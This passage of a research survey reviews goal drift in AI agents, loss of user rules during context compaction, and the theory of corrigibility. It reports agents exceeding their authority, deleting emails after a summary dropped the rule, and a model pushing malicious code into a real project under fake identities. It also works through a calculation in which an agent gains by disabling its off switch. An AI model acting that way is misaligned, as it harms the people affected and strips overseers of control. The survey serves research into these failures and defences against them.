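Ambiguity in the prompt explains some of the remaining drift. Menon and colleagues had added a sentence saying that the agent's budget included its existing investments. GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal after a handoff when the prompt included this sentence, but could not fully do so otherwise. The sentence helped most other models slightly or not at all, and Gemini without reasoning drifted slightly more with it.

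Another possible cause is that a model gives too little priority to its system prompt. To test this, the experimenters assigned profit as the goal in the system prompt, then added a user message asking for low emissions. They applied no other pressure.

| Model | After taking over a drifting run | When its own goal was reversed | When the user contradicted the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovered | Switched | Always followed the system prompt |
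| GPT-5-mini | Recovered | Switched | Always followed the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Recovered only partly | Switched | Usually followed the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Kept the old goal | Followed the system prompt more than any other non-GPT model |

The priority a model gives the system prompt poorly predicts how well it resists drift. Qwen3 adopted another agent's drift even though it gave the system prompt high priority. Gemini usually put the user first, yet it switched readily when the system prompt changed.

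A goal may also conflict with values that a model acquired in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three small coding models from 2025 a rule and 12 programming requests, with ten runs per condition. Comments in the code gave reasons to break the rule. One rule required GPT-5 mini to save time by skipping a repeated login check. When the comments favored security, it broke this rule in every run by the ninth request. It showed no such drift when the rule favored security and the comments favored speed.

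GPT-5 mini had resisted pressure well as a fund manager, so success in one setting does not guarantee it in another. Some of the rule-breaking without hostile comments may have been incompetence, because a second check did not confirm that it was deliberate. The comments also imitated security reviews and legal notices, and a programmer who found a real one might reasonably stop and ask whether the rule still applied.

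### Holding on to an outdated goal

An agent whose goal could not be changed would also be dangerous. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that better resist drift may also resist correction, and could pursue a harmful or deceptive goal for longer. The models that kept pursuing profits in the goal-reversal test show a mild version of this problem.

Suppose the shop owner tells the invoice agent to stop sending bills because the prices are wrong. If the agent treats this message as another distraction from its original task and keeps sending bills, it will harm the owner. But if a stranger emails the same demand, the agent should ignore it, at least until it has checked with the owner. A useful test therefore has to include both authorized changes and unauthorized pressure. An agent that simply repeats its earlier behavior will pass only the second part.

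Newer models can also have trouble switching completely. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) changed which group of tools an agent should use. When the correct group was new, only 34% of Claude Opus 4.8's choices came from it, because the agent kept adding tools from other groups. When an earlier rule returned, 97% of its choices came from the correct group. GPT-5.5 spread its choices just as widely after the change to a new group, but returned less cleanly to the old one. The Claude figures come from six runs, and the test measures how agents adapt to a new rule when nothing pressures them to abandon a goal.

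### Work that passes between models

Inherited drift matters because agents often continue work that another model began. A user may start with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one if it performs poorly, or a harness may assign different stages to different models. The new model then receives a record of decisions it might not have made.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, found that models with publicly available weights pick up working habits from the histories they inherit. On shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned budgets and verification more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it mentioned them almost as rarely as the smaller model did. Inheriting a weaker model's history generally lowered performance, even when both models had succeeded and failed on the same earlier tasks. Models picked up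 fewer habits when they were given summaries of the history instead.

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when one model takes over another's coding task. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model always received the edited files, but the amount of history it received varied. The table shows how much of the stronger model's advantage over the weaker one remained.

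| History passed on | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the first model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| None | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

The stronger model did worse when it continued from a weaker model's record, while the weaker model did better with a stronger model's record. With the Claude pair, discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus cost less ($0.90 per task, including the wasted work) than having Opus continue from the full record ($1.61).

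Both studies show that another model's history still affects how these newer models work. They measured skill and habits, so they do not show that the newer models inherit a wrong goal. Someone who suspects that an agent has drifted could give its successor the original instructions and the current files without the old conversation. The successor would still need any instructions added later in that conversation, and a summary may omit them.

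### Evidence from newer models

None of the stock-trading experiments included the leading models of late 2026, and the closest recent studies measure related problems. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut that exceeded the agent's authority. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for extra details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of the tasks but overstepped in 57% of its runs. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% but completed 27% of the tasks, so it may have overstepped less because it often didn't get far enough to do so.

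These agents were still pursuing the user's goal rather than gradually abandoning it, and most of the overstepping consisted of gathering too much data early on. The tasks were designed to tempt the agents, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. For 86% of the analyzed tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the shortcut was usually unnecessary. However, when people checked 20 tasks, they judged the permitted route feasible in only 70%.

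OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company used internally for long tasks. OpenAI paused access to the model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and reports that training them to remember kept a model aligned for longer. This suggests that forgetting is one cause of misbehavior, although in the 2025 experiments, distance from an instruction did not explain most of the drift.

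In its September system card covering Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the violations it found in monitored use appeared in fewer than 0.01% of outputs and served the user's task, not an independent goal. These findings are reassuring about hidden goals, but they do not measure whether agents gradually lose track of their assigned goals.

### Runs of days, weeks and a simulated year

Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a run uses many millions of tokens and each score is the average of five runs. An Andon Labs slide published by AI Engineer (2026) lists the test at 2,000 turns and the others at 175 or fewer.

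In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182 (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, which broke an agreement but could still have served the goal of making money. A high balance is evidence that an agent can stay on a task for a long time. Because a low balance could result from drift, poor forecasts or a stronger competitor, measuring drift would also require checking individual decisions against the assigned goal.

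*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a clearer case of apparent drift, in which a Claude agent ran a real vending business. Over three weeks, customers repeatedly persuaded the agent to lower its prices. It eventually set them to zero, gave away stock and bought a live fish, and the business went broke. Each concession may have looked like good customer service, but together they defeated the goal of making a profit. The agent may also have been a poor negotiator, so even this case does not clearly distinguish drift from incompetence.

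Later reports are more favorable. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the vending agent at Anthropic's San Francisco office was doing so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring". After a year, he doubted that people could do much better. Both are the operator's own assessments, and commercial success does not measure how often the agent strayed and recovered.

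Researchers have begun to build systems to study longer runs. *Emergence World* (2026) places ten agents in each of five simulated worlds for 15 simulated days, partly to look for changes in behavior over time. Four of the worlds each use a different model, and the fifth mixes all four, which could help show whether agents pick up one another's behavior. *Springdrift* (2026) describes one agent that operated on 19 days of a 23-day deployment and kept records that let people reconstruct its decisions. The paper describes its evidence as limited and recommends comparing several agents across different operators and kinds of work.

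## Losing instructions when a long history is summarised

In most of the drift experiments, the agent's goal stayed in its context throughout the run. A person who works with an agent for days also gives it many smaller instructions, and the history eventually outgrows the context window. If the harness leaves an instruction out when it shortens the history, the agent has no sign that the instruction existed.

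### From a full history to a summary

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how Codex and similar agents handle this.

1. Trigger. The harness counts tokens and starts compaction at a threshold below the context window.
2. Summary. It sends the whole history to the model with a fixed prompt asking for a summary.
3. Replacement. It puts the summary in the context in place of the history.
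4. Continuation. The agent works from the summary and adds new messages and results. The next compaction summarizes all of this, including the old summary.

The harness usually keeps the full record on disk, but the agent does not work from it. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that making a new summary of an 800,000-token history for a single question would cost about $13 with Claude Fable 5, and that writing it would take about 26 minutes.

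Suppose the shop owner began by telling the invoice agent, "Don't email any customer until I've checked the invoice." After 200 steps, the model writes in a summary that the crash is fixed, the totals are tested, 40 invoices are ready, and the next step is to send them. The summary is accurate but leaves out the owner's instruction, so an agent that follows it will email the invoices before the owner has checked them.

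Compaction helps agents finish long jobs. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, Jithin VG and Ditto PS (2026) tested their own compaction tool on 100 software repairs, using a model with 27 billion parameters and a context window of about 49,000 tokens. The share of tasks solved rose from 41% to 53% in long sessions but hardly changed in short ones. Without compaction, the model often used up the rest of the window in one long stretch of reasoning, so a shorter history gave it more room to reason. The gain disappeared when sessions had a 45-minute limit, because summaries took a median of 161 seconds each.

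Compaction may affect models with larger windows less. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens and found little effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in long research and programming tasks. They argue that compaction does little harm in such tests because the goal never changes and the agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading its own files. A rule that a person typed into the conversation may not be in any file, so the agent may be unable to recover it.

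### Why a summary loses rules

A harness has to settle on a summary before anyone knows what the agent will need next. Tirmazi and colleagues write the later answer as

â = Int(Cond(X), q), where Cond(X) has at most B tokens.

Suppose an agent's history is summarised, and a model later answers a question from the summary alone. For a given error rate, the minimum length of the summary provably equals the length of the shortest message that would let someone who knows the question, but not the history, answer equally well. For example, if a history contains 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts and any of them may matter later, no summary shorter than 1,000 bits can guarantee a right answer every time. A later compaction may lose more information but cannot recover any, since it works from the earlier summary.

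This limit does not explain why rules disappear, because rules are short enough to fit in a summary. In one set of experiments described below, a rule took about 47 tokens. In another, summaries of 100,000-token histories were typically several hundred tokens long.

Salle and colleagues suggest that models leave rules out of summaries because they select what is needed to continue the task, and the rules are needed only to continue it correctly. Their prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but models still dropped them.

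Repeated compaction makes the problem worse. If a rule has a 90% chance of surviving each summary, its chance of surviving ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In one of Salle and colleagues' tests, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping or adapting the original code. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Losing the rules cannot explain why agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first compaction. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to restate it.

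*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors in the finished task will grow faster than linearly with the number of irreversible summaries, but notes that no existing set of tests can check this.

### An inbox and an order to wait

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, wrote on X that she had told her agent, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, to "confirm before acting" and then watched it rapidly delete her inbox. Business Insider quoted her that day as saying, "I had to RUN to my Mac mini."

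In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite both accounts as motivation for an experiment. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to." The harness compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletions.

In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterward. When the message after compaction repeated the rule, it still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

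The rule survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule (37%) and in two of the 25 where it survived (8%). Repeating the rule may not have been enough because a summary can also change the task. In one published session, the original request was to suggest deletions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails.

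The experiment shows that compaction can cause this kind of failure, but it does not establish what went wrong in Yue's inbox.

### Testing rules of different kinds

Wang and colleagues call such a rule a side constraint. It governs how the agent does a task and stays in force until the user changes or revokes it or its scope ends. Removing it leaves the main goal the same but changes which actions are acceptable. Their test suite, ConPact, covers five kinds of side constraint, shown here with examples from the invoice job.

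| Kind | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent does | "Don't email customers until I've checked the invoices." |
| Information | What it reveals | "Never show one customer's address to another." |
| Process | How it reaches a result | "Run the tests before every edit." |
| Preference | Which of several acceptable results it chooses | "Use the cheaper courier if both would do." |
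| Output | The form of its text | "Keep notes to customers under 50 words." |

They placed 15 such rules in long histories of three types: ordinary chat, work with tools, and long research tasks. After compaction, one model judged whether the rule was still there, and another was given a choice between following it and breaking it.

On average, the eight methods kept only 17% of the rules. The six that write summaries kept about 23%. Of the other two, one keeps the last five turns and the other deletes less informative words, and both lost almost all the rules. Results also depended heavily on the type of history. With the same summary prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules in research tasks but only 6.7% in chat. The chat histories joined more than 100 separate conversations on average, so a model might have treated an early rule as part of a finished topic, even though the rule began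 "For the rest of this session."

A rule near the end of the history survived summarisation more often. With one combination of model and prompt, retention in the histories with tool use was 36% for a rule in the first message, 57% for one in the middle and 80% for one in the last. Marking the rule as important or repeating it also helped, but neither made retention reliable.

Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of them.

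Salle and colleagues found much better retention in 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, where 81% of 269 user constraints survived the next compaction. Those sessions used Claude Code, while ConPact mostly tested smaller models. The 81% also includes descriptions of what to build, which ConPact does not count as side constraints. Only 6.2% of those descriptions disappeared, compared with 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. Retention was therefore closer to 64% for rules like those in ConPact.

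Losing a rule is only one reason agents break it. In the recorded breakdowns described earlier, the agent had clearly received most of the constraints it violated.

### Whether the rule or the agent failed

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, traced violations to the summary. An agent received a rule, worked on harmless tasks, and then got a request it could fulfill only by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden action. The study covered seven models and 1,323 runs.

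No model broke a rule while the full history was in its context. After the history was summarised once, the violation rate was 30% overall, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries, which raised the rate. In a separate test, when the limit was cut from 300 words to 15, the share of rules kept in the summaries fell from 88% to 23% and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%.

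Agents broke no rules in the 90 runs where a model judged that the rule had survived, and broke them in 38% of the 315 runs where it judged that the rule had not. Some of these runs tested conditions other than plain compaction. In a more direct test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out, and in none when the rule was restored to the same summary.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another continue the work, with 15 runs for each combination.

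| Share of runs that broke the rule | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary by DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| Summary by GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Summary by Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had looked safe because its own summaries kept the rule. When it worked from another model's summary, it broke the rule in about half of its runs. The agent also matters, since agents given DeepSeek's summaries broke the rule at rates from 33% to 93%. Chen therefore goes too far in concluding that only the summarizer causes the failure.

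Compaction raised violations of local rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse requests that violate general norms because of their training, so they depend less on a written rule. A safety test that uses only these requests could therefore miss the problem.

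The increase was zero when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved through compaction. It was 50 points for a standing instruction from the user, 45 for an entry in the agent's memory and 33 for text returned by a tool. An operator can protect a rule by putting it in the system message, but a shop owner who types one in the middle of a job usually can't put it there.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

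The harness can store rules separately and add them back after each compaction, which Chen calls pinning. Pinning reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. Agents with pinned rules also completed 99% of permitted actions, so they had not simply become more reluctant to act.

Wang and colleagues use a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to extract the rules from user messages. For each message, it checks whether an instruction would still apply if the user raised an unrelated matter several turns later. If so, it adds the instruction to a list that the harness appends to every summary. The extractor kept between 90.3% and 95.1% of the rules in the three types of history. Telling the summarizer to preserve constraints worked much less well, with at most 37.6% surviving in chat.

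Models followed the rules in 93.4% to 96.3% of cases with the list attached and in about 54% with the summary alone, which is close to chance because they chose between two answers. In another test, where the model could act freely, it followed the rule in 31.8% of scored cases with only the summary and in 99.7% when the experimenters added the rule after the summary.

These tests mostly measure whether a rule survives when it should, but an extractor also has to drop rules that no longer apply. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the extractor adds new rules, skips duplicates and instructions that apply only to the current task, and has no step for deleting a rule. Suppose the shop owner checks the invoices and writes, "They're fine, send them." After the next compaction, the agent could still have the ban on emailing and no record that the owner had lifted it.

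The opposite mistake, giving an agent a permission it doesn't have, is more dangerous. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied summaries that did this. In one example, a person approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval, but the summary included only the approval. Such false permissions were rare, appearing in 0.1% of the new summaries from one small open-weight model and at least 1.3% from another. In two sets of replays, agents given these summaries took unauthorized actions in 24 of 120 runs. That fell to 7 when Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral text, and to zero with the full history. Chu pooled the two sets only after seeing the results, and the drop was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs.

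Adding the correct rule may not cancel a false approval in a summary. When Chu planted a false approval in summaries, agents took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs, and in 42 when the harness also appended the true permissions. As in the inbox experiment, those agents had both the correct rule and a misleading summary in context. The harness therefore needs to correct the summary as well as attach the rule.

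Pinned rules can also conflict. The owner might first forbid sending any email without approval and later write, "Send overseas invoices as soon as they're ready." The second message could be an exception to the first rule or a replacement for it, and it is harder to tell which if the list has no dates or sources. Agents also have difficulty knowing who wrote a message. In Chen's tests, a fake message announcing that the operator had replaced the pinned rules led agents to break them in 17% of runs. Labeling the rules as impossible to override reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine changes need a separate, trusted channel, because anyone who can add text to the context can claim to be the operator.

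Other rules expire. A harness can check the date if the owner says not to touch the price list until Friday, but if the ban lasts "until the sale is over", someone has to tell the agent when the sale ends. Each pinned rule therefore needs the same details as the postal code note: its source, scope and date, and who may revoke it. When the owner changes a rule, the harness should update the existing entry instead of adding another.

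### Keeping the facts and losing the reasons

Pinning works only for rules that someone can quote. An agent's reasons for choosing one approach over another are harder to extract, and the agent may never have written them down in the history being summarised.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, found such a case in a coding session. A user wanted to copy text from a terminal program without stray line breaks and spaces. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, worked out that an extension could intercept the program's own copy function, and decided to build one. The harness compacted the history before the agent wrote the extension. The agent then built a workaround and told the user the mouse copy could not be intercepted.

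Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before the compaction, changing only how the harness shortened the history. For the runs without compaction, they also had to give the model a larger context window.

| Treatment of the history | Runs that kept the original plan |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| User's messages and agent's visible text kept word for word | 24 of 35 |
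| Default summary by the model | 13 of 35 |
| Short digest made without a model | 12 of 35 |

The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which the default summarizer does not receive. In 26 of the 35 default summaries, the model wrote as fact that an extension could not intercept the copy function. Agents then sometimes treated this claim as their own finding. Five runs abandoned the plan even after finding the object that made it possible. Agents whose history had not been summarized raised some of the same doubts, but their context still contained the reasoning that had resolved those doubts.

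Agents that already had the plan in mind when they reread the relevant code kept the plan in 86% of runs, compared with 44% of runs for agents that read the code without it. The best of the three compaction methods preserved more of the text and actions that followed from the decision, so agents could more easily infer what they had been trying to do. With this method, they could also see what had been removed and search the full record.

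This is one case, and Woolford designed the method that did best. Abandoning the plan was not always a bad choice, since some of the alternatives were reasonable. But GPT-6.1 Terra, like the small model, lost the plan when it continued the same session from default summaries, keeping it in none of 20 runs. With a version of Woolford's method that could not recover the earlier reasoning, it kept the plan in 14 of 20.

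## Why an agent would accept correction

Keeping a person's instructions in the context is useful only if the agent follows them. When the shop owner tells the invoice agent to stop, the agent may have concluded that the owner is wrong about the plan. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that an agent with a fixed goal also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal afterward.

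Some researchers try to give agents a reason to want correction. Developers mostly train current models directly to accept it, even when the models disagree.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a robot that wants whatever is good for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*, and it has three options.

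1. Act immediately, which is worth *U*.
2. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. Defer, by proposing the action and waiting. The person either allows it, which is worth *U*, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

The robot doesn't know *U*, so it has to compare averages, written E. Acting is worth E[*U*] and switching off is worth 0. A person who judges correctly allows the action only when *U* is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. It follows that

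E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Deferring is therefore never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, even if it is fairly confident the action is good.

The proof requires that the person's decision be connected to *U* and that the robot treat a stop as evidence that its plan was bad. If the switch went off at random, waiting would only add a chance of blocking a good action or carrying out a bad one.

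The off-switch game is a simple example of an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In an assistance game, the person and the robot both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. The robot has to learn it from what the person does.

### How often the person can be wrong

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision at rate *e*. Acting is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 10(2*p* − 1). If the agent defers, it gains 10 when the person allows a good action and loses 10 when the person mistakenly allows a bad one. Deferring is therefore worth

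10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*).

When *p* is above one half, acting is better than switching off. Deferring is better than acting only if *e* is below 1 − *p*, meaning that the person is wrong less often than the agent would be.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the person errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
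| 60% | 2.0 | 5.0 | 40% |
| 80% | 6.0 | 7.0 | 20% |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.0 | 10% |
| 98% | 9.6 | 8.8 | 2% |

Learning from feedback can therefore weaken an agent's reason to defer. Suppose the shop owner errs 5% of the time. When the invoice agent is new and its proposals are right 60% of the time, deferring is worth 5.5 and acting 2. After a year of corrections, its proposals are right 98% of the time, and deferring is worth 9.3 and acting 9.6. The agent now does better without asking, even though the owner's judgment is as good as before.

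Sometimes an agent should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also model a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and who allows an action with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)),

where β measures how error-prone the person is. (The e in this formula is the mathematical constant, not the error rate.) If β is 5, the person allows an action worth 1 about 55% of the time and an action worth 10 about 88% of the time. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over its best alternative is

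Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(correction).

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's approval depends on the action's value. The second is the expected loss from being overruled if the person's decisions were unrelated to that value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

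Gains and losses are rarely equal, and a large enough possible loss can restore the reason to defer. If a good action gains *G* and a bad one loses *L*, deferring beats acting when (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)*L* is greater than *p* × *e* × *G*. An agent that is 98% sure (*p* = 0.98), working for a person who errs 10% of the time (*e* = 0.1), should still defer if the possible loss is more than about 5.4 times the possible gain. The possible loss at PocketOS was above that threshold.

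Designers could also make an agent less certain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the agent's incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### When the agent has the wrong idea of the goal

The proof assumes that the robot is uncertain in the right way. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove the incentive to obey. In the example, a robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. Both values of θ are equally likely, and only the person knows which is correct.

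In 10% of cases, the robot's code has a plus sign where the minus should be. The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it calculates that the risky option is worth 2 or 54. It prefers that option either way, so nothing the person tells it about θ can change its decision. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the robot calculates that shutting down is always worse. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ = 1, and the person loses 50, which is a loss of 2.5 when averaged over all cases. Since no case can gain more than 2, the person loses on average whatever they do.

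Carey then tries several repairs.

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown instruction | The person gains 0.9 on average, unless the robot can avoid the situation in which the shutdown button works |
| Give the robot a large reward for shutting down | It obeys, but a robot with correct code also shuts itself down and does nothing useful |
| Pay the robot what it expected to earn by continuing | It no longer minds shutting down, but even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make it do so |

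Another possible safeguard is to let the person choose every action at first and give the robot control only if its model predicts those choices well. Carey objects that a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one may treat them as the same action, predict it perfectly, and then perform the bad one. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, that works even if the rest of the system contains errors, and that the robot has no incentive to remove. Carey thinks such a system could fit within an assistance game, so the objection is to relying on uncertainty alone.

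The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has another objection, called fully updated deference. An agent in an assistance game defers because the person knows something about the goal that it doesn't. But the agent can learn this by observing the person, and once it has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as part of a dispute between MIRI and Russell's research group at Berkeley.

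An agent that expects to become a better judge than its owner may have a reason to resist correction now. Suppose its action has a 60% chance of being good and the owner errs 10% of the time, so deferring is worth 10 × (0.60 − 0.10), or 5. The agent could instead disable the off switch, study the owner's records and decide for itself with a 2% error rate. That would be worth 10 × (0.60 − 0.02), or 5.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which their game excludes because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal.

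The agent's refusal to defer might do little harm if it learned the right goal. But if its method of learning is wrong, more evidence could make it confident in the wrong goal, and it would then treat an attempt to correct it as the person's mistake. This objection therefore depends on the same kind of design error as Carey's.

An agent always has more to learn about what people want, because their wishes change and new situations arise. The shop owner might change couriers next month, for example. The agent therefore still has a reason to defer on unfamiliar decisions, but not on routine ones where it makes fewer mistakes than the owner. Designers could also keep the agent uncertain by making it believe that it can't learn the goal from people's behavior, but then it would learn nothing from a person reaching for the off switch and would have no reason to defer.

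### Rules for an agent that disagrees

Language-model agents learn how to respond to correction from training, not by solving this game, so a developer can train them to accept it however confident they are. Deferring gives worse results when the agent really is more reliable than the person. In the example with a 98% chance of success and a person who errs 10% of the time, it loses 0.8 points per decision. But deferring protects against overconfidence. If the agent believes it is right 98% of the time and is actually right 70% of the time, acting is worth 4 points and deferring is worth 6.

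The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 follows this approach. Anthropic wants Claude to support legitimate human oversight even when it is confident in its own judgment. If Claude thinks a person is wrong, it can object openly, and it can refuse to help with something it considers seriously unethical. But it should not lie, sabotage the work, or resist being shut down or retrained.

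The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. A model that thinks the user is making a mistake can push back politely, but should respect the user's final decision unless it conflicts with higher-ranking instructions. The model must not adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as a goal of its own.

Microsoft released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and it must let a task fail if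 the only way to complete it is to work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Suppose the shop owner orders the agent to restore a $5 delivery charge after telling customers it would be $6. The agent can point out the conflict. If the owner insists, it can make the change, or decline if it has a serious ethical objection. None of these three sets of rules allows it to claim it made the change while secretly leaving the charge at $6. After an open refusal, the owner can change the charge some other way, which they would have no reason to do if they believed a false report.

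### Knowing that an action is wrong and doing it anyway

Published rules describe how developers want a model to behave, but training may not fully produce that behavior. Some models in the goal-reversal tests kept pursuing their old goal, and some agents in the interruption tests accepted a correction but never acted on it. Those agents may have misunderstood what to do, but an agent can also take an action that it would call harmful if asked.

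In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They started from a summary of the run just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. They either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. When asked, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds once about four pieces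 had been added. When it continued the task, however, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked, although for three of them the gap between their answers and their actions was unclear when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

Using reflection as a safeguard assumes that an agent will not take an action it can recognize as harmful. In these tests, the models often recognized the harm only when someone asked about it. A harness could therefore pause before a risky action, ask the model whether the action would hurt anyone or exceed the model's authority, and block it if the answer is yes. The harness has to do the blocking because an agent may see a warning in its context and continue anyway, as some did in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced.

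Such a check would also need good evidence. With fewer than about four additions, Mythos 5 usually did not label the attack both harmful and out of bounds, so a direct question might not have stopped the original attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they did not test this explanation. If it is right, a model's answer when asked whether it would accept correction is weak evidence of what it will do 300 steps into a job.

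Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general releases. Those conditions made the attack possible, but Anthropic did not attribute the behavior to them alone. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

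Newer Claude models attacked less often in follow-up tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the drop came from better training or from the models' greater awareness of being tested. If awareness explains it, the models might behave worse in ordinary use, where they have less reason to suspect a test.

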